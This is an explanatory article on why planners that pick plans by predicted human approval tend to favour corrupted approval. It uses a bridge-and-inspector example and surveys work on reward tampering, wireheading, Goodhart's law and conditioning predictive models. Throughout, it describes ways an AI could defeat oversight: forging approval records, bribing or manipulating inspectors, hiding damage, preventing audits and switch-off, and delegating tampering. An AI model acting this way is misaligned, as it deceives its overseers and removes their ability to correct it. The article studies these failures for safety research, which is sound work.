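# Approval checks inside a planner's predicted world: why selecting on predicted approval favours corrupted approval

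## What is an approval check inside a predicted world?

An approval check is a step in which a person looks at a piece of work, or at evidence of it, and records a verdict. Examples include building inspections and passengers' star ratings of taxi rides. In artificial intelligence, such checks help steer systems whose goals nobody can write down in full. The system acts or proposes actions, and a person marks what is acceptable. The recorded verdict (a pressed button, a rating, a signature) is the approval signal.

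Some systems choose their actions by forecasting the results. A world model predicts what will follow from a given action, and a planner compares courses of action by those predictions and picks one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the model, which takes a current state and an action and returns the next state, from goals and rewards, which belong to the planner's side. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) writes the model as s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a), meaning that the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state s and the action a. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point produces a predicted history.

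A state can include beliefs and social relations as well as the positions of objects. These also change in response to actions, and Chu and colleagues count their dynamics among the things a world model may have to learn. Once a model covers the person who gives the approval, the approval check lies inside the predicted world, because the planner can forecast her verdict and how it would differ under another plan.

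Some world models cannot represent persuading people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, whose mostly hand-built model included roads, curbs and cyclists but could not express any action to manipulate or threaten people. Hibbard contrasts the car with an imagined company server that talks with everyone and learns in detail who influences whom. A planner with a model like the server's can represent persuading an inspector as readily as pouring concrete.

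### The bridge and its inspector

Suppose a town wants a bridge over its river and gives the job to a planner. The planner can order steel, hire crews, install equipment on the site and send messages. When the work ends, a camera on the bank takes pictures. An inspector in an office looks at them, and if she believes the bridge is sound, she presses an "approve" button. A computer records the press. The designers have set the planner to choose its plan based on what it predicts that record will contain.

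There are six things between the riverbank and the stored verdict, including the bridge and the record, and each is a variable in the world model.

| Link | What it ordinarily depends on | How a plan could change it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge (b) | Design, steel, workmanship | Build it well or badly |
| Camera (c) | Whoever installed it | Turn it towards another bridge |
| Picture (i) | Bridge and camera | Swap the image file on its way to the office |
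| Inspector's belief (j) | The picture and her training | Send her a false engineering report |
| Button (k) | Her belief | Pay her to press it |
| Record (v) | The button | Write "approved" into the database |

If the state of the bridge and the state of the camera vary independently once the plan is fixed, the predicted probability of a verdict v under a plan a is

P(v | a) = Σ P(b | a) · P(c | a) · P(i | b, c, a) · P(j | i, a) · P(k | j, a) · P(v | k, a),

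where the sum runs over all combinations of b, c, i, j and k. The plan appears in every factor. The town has a simpler formula in mind, one in which a appears only in P(b | a) and the rest of the chain carries the condition of the bridge to the record. But an accurate world model will contain the other dependences too, because they are real. Someone can in fact turn the camera.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for whether an agent could have an incentive to influence part of such a chain. The test uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to the reward. All six links of the bridge example lie on such paths. The paper stresses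 that a path shows only that the incentive is possible, so the diagram alone doesn't establish that the planner has it.

This case is far from the textbook picture of a decision-maker. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the textbook agent to a man playing a video game, who acts through the controller, observes through the screen, and is not part of the game. A real agent is inside the environment it acts on and is made of the same kind of parts. The inspector's button and its wiring are also ordinary objects in the world the planner acts on, like the girders.

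### Corrupted and mistaken approval

An approval can be wrong even when every link works as it ordinarily does. The bridge may have a crack below the waterline, where no camera points, or the inspector may be unable to tell a bad weld from a good one. She then approves a poor bridge in good faith. This is mistaken approval, meaning approval of a poor result by a check that nobody interfered with.

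Approval is corrupted when it occurs because the sensors, the record or the person's judgement were changed, and not because the result is good. Every entry below the first row in the table's right-hand column would produce corrupted approval. The definition depends on the cause of the approval, whatever the quality of the bridge, so if the planner builds a sound bridge and also forges the record, the forged approval is still corrupted. All these cases look the same in the database.

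*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats both kinds of failure as one problem. Reinforcement learning is the training of systems by reward, and the paper's model has a true reward, an observed reward, and a function for each state of the world that turns the first into the second. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for a high score, and lost every race. In another, an imagined house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper calls both rewards corrupt. In the narrower terms used for the bridge, the boat's score is a mistaken approval, because the scoring program ran exactly as written, and the robot's reward is a corrupted approval.

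*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the narrower definition of wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. If the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly, the paper counts this as ordinary reward hacking.

Tampering is harder to distinguish from legitimate action near the bridge end of the chain. Suppose the planner holds a photograph of a finished bridge in front of the lens. The camera still records whatever is in front of it. For this case, the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues looks instead at the relation between the picture and the features that matter for the task. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes that relation outside its intended range of variation. Holding up the photograph does this, but moving the camera for a better angle does not. A coat of paint that happens to cover a crack is harder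 to classify. Bridges need paint, yet a plan might include an extra coat whose only effect on the forecast is to hide the damage. The range depends on what the designers intended, and they may never have formed an intention about cases like this.

### Three ways to use a predicted verdict

The most direct way to use an approval check is to search over plans. The planner computes P(approved | a) for each plan a it can consider and carries out the one with the highest value (arg max over a). This procedure does not depend on how unusual the chosen plan is.

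A second method draws a limited number of plans from some source of ordinary proposals, scores each, and keeps the best. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes such a system. A language model proposes several plans for recovering from harm, and a second model, trained on pairs of plans that people had compared, picks the one with the highest score. This score predicts how people would judge the plan, not what an inspector will record after it has run, but the selection step is the same. With ten proposals, the method keeps one plan in ten, and the smaller the fraction kept, the stronger the selection.

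The third way needs no scores. A generative model, meaning one that produces samples from a learned distribution, could write out complete histories of bridge projects, from first order to final record. Conditioning restricts that distribution to the histories in which a given thing is observed. If h is a history whose record reads "approved", then

P(h | approved) = P(h) / P(approved),

and every history without the approval gets probability zero. The approved histories keep their relative odds. A system can draw one of them and carry out the actions it contains. The condition here is an observation conditional, since it concerns what the record shows and leaves open whether the bridge is sound.

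Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains an early thought experiment with an approval check inside such a conditioned world. A device called the Outcome Pump resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It can also shift the odds of an outcome by varying the chance of a reset. If that chance is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The user in the story wants his mother out of a burning building, so he has the device favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets nearly every future in which the user presses it. He reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so this future passes the check. The story shows that this kind of check can't distinguish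 a user who is content from one who was prevented from objecting. Yudkowsky's subject was the difficulty of stating a wish completely, and the story is not evidence of how often selection would produce such an ending.

### A bridge and a picture of a bridge

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the general gap behind this example. (Arbital was a reference site that covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.) An environmental goal concerns something in the world, such as a bridge that will bear traffic, while a sensory goal concerns the system's inputs, such as a picture of a bridge or the word "approved". People nearly always have environmental goals, but the system receives only sense data and a reward signal.

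In the article's example, a camera points at a room with a plate in it, and a human observer presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. A weak system can get the button pressed only by putting an apricot there, so the goal of getting the button pressed coincides with the goal of supplying an apricot. A more capable system could make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, or gain control of the button. It could also alter the connection between the button and its own input, or take over that input directly.

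Arbital turns this into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the article was written. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is the goal. In the first phase, a limit on the system's actions keeps the variables from Eₘ₊₁ on at zero, and under that limit the reward R equals E₁. In the second phase the limit is removed, and some settings of those later variables yield reward while E₁ is zero. These settings are easier to reach than the goal. The article predicts that current training methods would produce a system that achieves the goal in the first phase and switches to the easier route in the second. Good behaviour in the first phase would not show whether the system was pursuing the goal or the reward, because the two are equal there. In the bridge example, the first phase might be a run of small footbridges for which the planner could order only timber and labour, and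 the second might begin when it gets access to the camera network.

This toy problem depends heavily on the assumption that the false route is easier. That is doubtful for apricots, because a real one costs very little. The difference between the two kinds of goal should matter most when the real thing is expensive and evidence of it is cheap, as with a bridge and a picture of a bridge.

### Early history

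Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) raised the worry about captured rewards before later papers made it precise. It describes AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments and maximises expected reward. In a short remark near the end, Hutter noted that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human "teachers", or by threatening them. If there were no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack into the reward feedback directly. He thought it would probably resist doing so, because hacking would be unlikely to help its long-term survival.

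In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) turned this point into a criticism of all reward maximisers. Such an agent, by definition, acts to maximise the reward it expects to observe. It may learn that serving human goals brings reward in some circumstances, but Dewey argued that this would not hold for agents of human or higher intelligence. The agent ranks possible futures only by the rewards they contain, so a future with a sound bridge and a future with a forged record rank equally if both contain the same approval. Dewey proposed scoring futures with a utility function instead. His criticism applies to agents that maximise reward by construction, and whether training by reward produces such agents is a separate question.

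In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", which the observations pass through before they reach the agent. The box runs whatever program the agent gives it, and at the start it leaves the observations unchanged.

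The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to output the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau also worked out a level of confidence in the box's existence at which the agent will do this. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p. Refusing it is worth less than 1 − p(1 − r̄), even assuming the agent earns full reward in a world without a box. These bounds are equal at p = 1/(2 − r̄), so the agent uses the box once p reaches that value, if not before. The threshold is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5, and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9. A higher r̄ raises the threshold, but as long as r̄ is below 1, a sufficiently confident agent uses the box.

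Two more of their four agents do the same. One pursues a goal defined on its observations and has the box produce the shortest sequence that counts as success. The other gets utility from correct predictions and uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it would learn little about the outside world from its own program. The paper presents these results as "statements" and "arguments" and does not claim rigorous proofs throughout. It also assumes the box is available, so the results don't show how hard it would be to build one.

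Ring and Orseau argue from a simplified case that, when the environment can overwrite the agent's code, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Hutter hoped that concern for survival would hold an agent back, but this agent still uses the box to secure its reward. The box deceives it only about the reward, and it uses its other observations to help protect the code that keeps the box running.

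Small trained agents have since done something similar. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), researchers tested, on two tasks, agents that could fill their own reward signal. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked.

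## Why does selecting on predicted approval favour corrupted approval?

Selecting on predicted approval favours corrupted approval even when the world model is perfectly accurate. Suppose the model in the bridge example gives every possible history of the project its correct probability, including those in which someone turns the camera or edits the database. An inaccurate model would add further errors, but the argument relies only on Bayes' rule and some assumptions about how often different events happen.

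### Three routes to an approved record

A bridge project can end with an approved record in three ways. The bridge may be good, and an undisturbed check approves it. Someone may have interfered with the check, whatever the bridge is like. Or the bridge may be poor and the check errs without any interference. Each of these routes has a prior probability P(r), which is how often the situation arises before anyone looks at the record, and a chance P(approved | r) of ending in approval. Among the approved histories, the share of route r is

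P(r | approved) = P(r) · P(approved | r) / Σ P(r′) · P(approved | r′),

where the sum runs over all three routes.

The formula works backwards from an observation to its possible causes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with buried treasure. If someone discovers treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. An approved record is likewise evidence about earlier events, and tampering is one of the events that would explain it.

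These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real planner. In 10 million histories of an easy project, such as building a footbridge over a stream, a prior of 1 in 100 for good results gives 100,000 histories with a good bridge. The inspector approves 90% of those, or 90,000. Corruption has a prior of 1 in 100,000 and always yields approval, which adds 100 approved histories. Nearly all the rest contain poor bridges, and an uncorrupted check wrongly approves 1 in 100,000 of them, which adds about 99. Of the roughly 90,200 approved histories, 99.8% contain a good bridge that the inspector properly approved.

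Now suppose the project is hard, say a span longer than anyone has built, and the prior probability of a good result falls to 1 in a million. The other figures stay the same. Only 10 of the 10 million histories now contain a good bridge, and the inspector approves 9 of them. There are still 100 corrupted approvals and about 100 mistaken ones. About 4% of all approvals are therefore for good bridges, while 48% are corrupted and 48% are mistaken.

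The inspector and her camera are as reliable as before. But the condition keeps only about one history in 48,000 in the hard case, compared with one in 111 in the easy case, so the same instruction ("show me an approved bridge") selects much more strongly. With these figures, good bridges make up less than half of the approved histories once their prior drops below about 1 in 45,000.

On the hard task, the odds of a good history against a corrupted one are 1 to 10 before conditioning on approval and 0.9 to 10 afterwards. Conditioning slightly favours corruption because a corrupted check always approves, while an undisturbed check rejects a tenth of the good bridges. The check works very well against poor bridges with untampered evidence, removing nearly ten million of them, but it offers no protection against corruption. The easy task goes well only because good footbridges were a thousand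 times more common than tampering before conditioning.

The argument assumes that corruption does not become rarer as the task becomes harder. This is reasonable for the bridge, because writing "approved" into a database takes the same few keystrokes whatever the length of the span. A town might guard the records of an expensive bridge more closely, which would lower the prior probability of corruption. But people may also be more tempted to cheat on a failing project, which would raise it.

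*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a mathematical example with the same structure. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It takes a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and passes n if the remainder after division by n is a. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. If someone picks large numbers at random until one passes, the result is almost certainly prime. Passing is weaker evidence of primality when the number must also have some property that is rare among primes and common among composites. In an extreme case, the number must be a multiple of 3, larger than 3, that passes for every a. No prime is a multiple of 3 larger than 3, so only Carmichael numbers such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17) qualify.

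The Outcome Pump, the imaginary device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs, has the same kind of limit. In Yudkowsky's story, if a user asks for something too improbable, the pump breaks down mechanically instead of producing it. A breakdown also ends the resetting, so when the requested outcome is less likely than a breakdown, the resetting is more likely to end in a breakdown.

### Adding more checks

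An obvious response is to ask for more evidence. Suppose the town adds two more inspectors, each with her own camera, and accepts the bridge only if all three approve. Let their errors be independent, and suppose for now that any corruption still defeats all three at the same prior of 1 in 100,000. (It might consist of one edit to the database that stores all the verdicts.) For the hard task, 10 million histories then give these numbers of approvals:

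| Checks required | Good | Corrupted | Mistaken | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 100 | almost 0 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 100 | almost 0 | 3.4% |

The second check eliminates nearly all the mistaken approvals, leaving almost none for further checks to remove. With three checks, about 7% of the approved histories are good and about 93% are corrupted. Even if undisturbed inspectors never rejected a good bridge, the good share could not exceed 1 in 11, because there are ten corrupted histories for every good one. Similarly, trying a second value of *a* in the Fermat test eliminates most of the accidental passes, but a Carmichael number passes however often the test is repeated.

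The share also falls after the second check. Each additional inspector has a 10% chance of rejecting a good bridge but never rejects a corrupted approval, so each one added makes a unanimous approval more likely to be corrupted. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for a Roman pot that may come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay errs 30% of the time, but one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose process makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Five positive results in a row raise the probability of British origin to about 95%. Further positive results lower it, eventually to 50%, because a longer run is more likely to come from one of the unusual workshops.

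Gunn and colleagues applied the same calculation to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to condemn. Such a rule could help against unintended bias, but it would help less against a planner whose world model includes the rule, since a plan that controls the verdicts can include one dissent.

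Engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than the common cause. When common causes matter and individual failures are already fairly rare, Jones finds little benefit in more than two or three identical units.

The causes that components share can be hard to see. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses these shared failures at power plants. Plant operators have often tried to show that a failure was independent by pointing to different small parts in the redundant machines, or by testing the other machines successfully afterwards. The NRC considers this insufficient because the cause may be something all the machines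 share, such as a poor maintenance process. Similarly, three cameras from three manufacturers may look independent even though their pictures all pass through one office network.

### How much harder is it to corrupt three checks than one?

The figures above assumed the worst case, in which whatever corrupts one check corrupts all three. Let β be the probability that the other two checks are corrupted, given that the first one is. The prior probability that all three are corrupted is then β/100,000, and the results for the hard task change a great deal.

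If β is 1, the good share is 7%, as before. Jones reports that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and setting β to 0.1 gives a good share of 42%. The share rises to 88% when β is 1 in 100, and to almost 99% when β is 1 in 1,000. If the checks are corrupted independently, β is 1 in 10 billion, and practically every approved history contains a good bridge. Additional checks can therefore be very effective, but only to the extent that no single event defeats them all. Jones recommends components with different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location. For the town, this would mean inspectors who keep separate records and don't receive their pictures through the same office.

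The one-tenth figure applies to accidental equipment failures and may be a poor guide to deliberate interference. Someone who wants the bridge approved, and finds that bribing one inspector was not enough, has a reason to bribe the second. That makes the failures dependent even when the checks share no hardware.

Everitt and colleagues show in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards that if at most q sources are corrupt and more than 2q report on the same thing, the majority must be right. For example, if one of three inspectors files a false report, the other two outvote that inspector. This guarantee does not apply if one edit changes all three reports.

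A separate alarm can report tampering with an approval check, but Arbital points out that a system whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to tamper with the alarm too. ARC adds a more general limit. However well the sensors are protected, a system could always defeat them with one simple action, which is to build another agent and give it the job of tampering. The probability of corruption therefore has a minimum that doesn't depend on the number of sensors. ARC doesn't consider this fatal, since people could supervise a system's actions closely and look for signs of such delegation.

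### Searching for the highest predicted approval

Conditioning on approval offers some protection because it roughly preserves how rare corruption is relative to good work. If corruption is a thousand times less common than good work, it will still be about nine hundred times less common among the approved histories. A search for the plan with the highest predicted approval lacks this protection because it takes no account of how rare a plan is.

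In the easy footbridge example, an honest plan builds the bridge well and has a 0.9 probability of approval, because the inspector rejects a tenth of good bridges. Another plan pays her, has the computer press the button if she hesitates, and is approved with probability 0.999. Conditioning on approval would almost always return a good footbridge. But as long as the planner can consider the second plan, the search returns it every time, even if only one proposal in a trillion would contain it.

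Drawing proposals at random and keeping the best one falls between the two. Suppose 1 proposal in 100,000 contains the second plan. With ten proposals, the chance that it turns up is 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 proposals it is 63%, and with a million it is more than 99.99%. Whenever the plan turns up, its score of 0.999 beats that of any honest proposal, so drawing more proposals makes a corrupt outcome more likely. In more general settings, how quickly the outcome goes wrong depends on how the errors in the score are distributed, especially on whether very large errors are common.

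ARC draws a related distinction between random and directed actions. It seems much easier to build sensors that random actions could not defeat than sensors that a powerful system could not defeat by trying. Sensors of the first kind lower the prior probability of corruption, which is valuable for conditioning but almost useless against an exhaustive search.

Everitt and colleagues describe the simplest version of the problem. An agent can choose between a state where the observed and true rewards are both 1 − ε and a state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is zero. If it maximises observed reward, it prefers the second state for any ε above zero. They also prove that, in the worst case, such an agent loses a fraction 1 − 1/n of the true reward it could have had, even in otherwise easy problems where n states might be corrupt and at most two are. With a hundred such states,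 the loss is 99%. The proof places the corruption where the observed reward is highest, so the theorem does not describe a typical case. But Everitt and colleagues note that their practical examples follow the same pattern, and that this would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the two ways approvals go wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. In one variant, selecting cases with high scores also selects for errors in the score, which is how mistaken approvals accumulate. In another, called causal Goodhart, someone acts on the system and breaks the link between score and goal. In their example, a teacher changes the grades, which raises scores without changing what students have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the causal variant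 requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding of how the system works. This fits the bridge example, where the planner's forecasts are all correct.

The search can also favour plans that combine good work with corruption. A plan that builds a sound footbridge and secures the button fails to win approval only if both methods fail. If they fail independently, its chance of approval is 1 − 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.9999, which is higher than either plan achieves alone. So a planner that scores plans only by predicted approval, with no penalty for tampering, will add corruption to honest work because doing so raises the chance of approval.

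The difference grows when the score counts approval over a long period. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best plan for a reward maximiser in control of its own reward would include preventing people from noticing and switching it off, which gives it incentives for deception and self-preservation. If the planner's score were how many months the bridge's record reads "approved", a plan that forged the record and prevented any later audit would score higher than one that only forged it.

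### When the effect is absent

Search does not favour corruption if no available plan can influence the check. Let h be the probability that an undisturbed check approves a good bridge, and e the probability that it approves a poor one. If the plan affects neither number and cannot interfere with the check, then

P(approved | a) = e + (h − e) · P(good | a).

As long as h is larger than e, the plan with the highest predicted approval is also the plan most likely to produce a good bridge. This is the simple formula the town first had in mind. The formula still permits mistakes, and it fails if some plans produce poor bridges that look especially good, because e then depends on the plan. For conditioning, keeping the planner away from the check solves only part of the problem, because a dishonest contractor could still forge the record, and the approved histories would still include those in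 which he does.

The preference also disappears if honest work is as likely to earn approval as tampering. The two plans then tie, and the planner needs another rule to decide, such as choosing the plan that uses fewer resources. Any advantage for tampering, however small, breaks the tie. Making approval equally likely also does little for conditioning. If the inspector approved every good bridge, the good share on the hard task with one check would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

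The town could instead make tampering less reliable than honest work. Suppose it guards the button so that the best attempt at corruption succeeds 60% of the time, and the inspectors reject the bridge after every failed attempt. The honest footbridge, at 0.9, now has the highest predicted approval, and adding tampering would lower it. But if the best honest plan for the long span has a 30% chance of approval, the search selects tampering again, even with the same guards in place. ARC fears that systems whose designers keep improving the measurements could follow this pattern, working well for a long time and then failing abruptly and catastrophically.

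## Is conditioning a generative model safer than searching for the best plan?

A search for the plan with the highest predicted approval picks one that forges approval, however rarely anyone would propose such a plan. Conditioning a generative model on approval takes that rarity into account, so it may seem a safer way to get plans. Hubinger and colleagues defend a version of this idea. They agree that it is dangerous to choose actions by what a model predicts its cameras will show. But planning is only one use for such a model, and they ask whether people could get valuable work from it by careful conditioning alone, without first finding a way to extract its information about the real state of the world.

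Whether conditioning is safer depends largely on what a condition can express. A predictive model forecasts observations that reach it through some channel, which Hubinger and colleagues call its "cameras". In the bridge example, the camera is a physical one. For a large language model, the camera is the whole process by which people write about events, websites publish the text, and a program collects and filters the pages for training. An observation conditional can specify only what comes through this channel, for example that a newspaper's website reports the opening of the bridge.

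The model's inference from such an observation depends on the information it already has, and more information can lead to a stranger explanation. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the model observes that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area can rule that out and might infer an earthquake instead.

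### When the condition is too unlikely

The paper's main example is a request for a full solution to the alignment problem. When Hubinger and colleagues gave this as a title to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, the model wrote as though it were presenting a solution. The added words changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but the result doesn't show whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution or just typical of documents that claim to contain one.

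With a stronger model, it also matters who the predicted author is. The players in an exceptionally strong chess game were almost certainly human in 1990 and almost certainly machines by 2022. Similarly, if a model is asked for a full alignment solution that appears within a year, its output depends on which author is more likely. Human researchers are very unlikely to succeed that quickly, but a deceptive AI might have written a false solution to manipulate its readers. If the model assigns more probability to the deceptive AI, its output is a guess at what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues note that this requires no examples of such systems in the training data, and that the guess could be dangerous even if the model is far from superintelligent.

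They derive a limit on how unlikely a condition can safely be. The reasoning is the same as for the hard bridge task, except that the corrupted check is replaced by a hidden AI that produces whatever observation the user asks for. If the model assigns such an AI a probability of 1 in 1,000, the AI accounts for about 1% of the matching histories when people would produce the requested text one time in ten, and about 91% when they would produce it one time in 10,000. Nobody knows what probability a capable model would assign, and the argument depends on the AI being able to fake every observation in the condition.

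One of several remedies Hubinger and colleagues discuss is for the user to ask for more observations, for example that the alignment textbook stays online for several days, did not first appear on 1 April, and carries cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. This should exclude parody and fiction, but it does little against an AI that can forge the endorsements too, for the same reason that extra inspectors do little against one edit to the database.

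Another remedy is to mark every training text with its date and web address. The user can then ask for a page that appeared on a given site, which is a stronger condition than asking for a text that names the site. But these labels are also observations, and the model's predictions may reflect the chance that some are false.

The main proposed remedy is to make the model predict text written by people. A condition might say that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, so nobody could have built a powerful AI since. This lowers the chance of a future AI author but can't rule out one that already exists. Each added condition also makes the whole request less likely, which brings it closer to the limit. Splitting a long project into many short ones keeps each request likely, but the user can't feed the result of one into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight is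 less likely than the same research appearing over a year. The risk also accumulates across separate requests. If each has an independent chance p of returning a deceptive AI's text, the user should expect one such text in about 1/p requests.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that the approach stops working for tasks beyond what some group of people could do under ideal conditions in, say, five years. They also describe a circularity, in that predicting the future is more dangerous the more likely that future is to contain misaligned AI. Conditioning therefore reduces the overall risk only if the user can steer the predictions towards worlds safer than the one the model expects.

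### Reading a text and copying an action

Hubinger and colleagues want to read a text out of the conditioned model's predicted world, while a planner would carry out the actions that preceded the approval in that world. These uses are exposed to different kinds of corruption.

Suppose the town asks for the design of an approved long-span bridge, and in most approved histories a rival contractor has bribed the inspector. A design taken from such a history is probably bad, even if the town itself would never bribe anyone. If the planner copies only its own actions from the history, it doesn't copy the rival's bribe. Everything else depends on the real world, where the rival may be honest.

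The formula for copying makes this precise. Let π₀(a) be the share of all histories that contain plan a. Among the approved histories, the share becomes

π₊(a) = π₀(a) · P(approved | a) / P(approved).

Conditioning on approval raises a plan's probability to the extent that the plan makes approval more likely than average. A plan in which the planner forges approval therefore gains a great deal. An accident that is equally likely under every plan adds about the same amount to each plan's chance of approval, so it gives no plan an advantage.

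Suppose a database fault marks 1% of all projects "approved", whatever the builders do. Half the projects follow a careful plan that would otherwise win approval 1% of the time, and half follow a cheap plan that would never win it. The fault is then present in about two thirds of the histories that end in approval. Although conditioning on approval keeps only those histories, a planner that copies plans from them wins approval only about 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% without conditioning. The improvement is small because conditioning selected heavily for the fault, which the planner cannot cause.

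Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing these two distributions. Histories selected for success contain lucky events as well as the actions taken, and a system that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The two distributions are the same when nothing outside the system is random, as in text generation, where each new word is simply added to the words before it.

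### Models that count on luck

Some AI systems act by conditioning on a high score. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward still to come. A user then enters a high return, and the system takes the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that such systems can fail badly when outcomes are partly random.

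In their simplest example, one action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player chose among them at random, so two thirds of the episodes that paid 1 used the first action and one third used the second. A system conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although always choosing the first action would pay 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already correct.

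Conditioning on the best recorded result can be even worse. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between an action that yields +10 or −10 with equal probability and one that yields 6 or 4 with equal probability. The second has a better average (5 against 0) and a better worst case (4 against −10). But only the first can yield 10, so a system conditioned on 10 always takes it. They were concerned with self-driving cars, where this bias means assuming that other drivers will cooperate.

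Paster and colleagues also proved that a conditioned system can reliably reach its goal only if learning that the goal was reached gives no further information about how the environment responded to the actions. A high return usually fails this test because it is evidence of good luck. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups that carry as little information as possible about luck, and conditions on the average return of a group. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a win earned a reward of 1, the best average return was 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.81 for ESPER. Giving the ordinary method twenty times as much data made no difference.

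Applied to approval checks, this remedy would count reliable tampering as skill rather than luck, although Paster and colleagues did not study tampering. Suppose the episodes were bridge projects and the return were 1 for a recorded approval. Averaging would remove the credit for an approval caused by a chance database fault. It would not reduce the credit for a forgery that works every time, because the planner's own action causes that approval. A group of projects that all forged the record would have an average return of 1, while the honest footbridge projects would average 0.9.

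### Actions that depended on hidden knowledge

Copying can also fail because the people in the recordings knew something the model does not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

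The model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a one-half probability of containing the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model is certain that the prize is there, and it is correct, because an expert would open box 1 only if it held the prize.

Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the history. Then it makes the same inference as before:

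P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1.

The model would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that box. The true probability is one half, since a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention sets the action from outside and cuts its usual connection to earlier causes. The model may still infer what the action will lead to, but it may not infer why someone would have taken it. The probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at one half, and so

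P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

This calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. The recordings don't provide that information, because the expert's knowledge is missing from them.

Ortega and colleagues showed the effect over twenty rounds with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the imitated expert chose the best one 60% of the time. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they printed. In one of those, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

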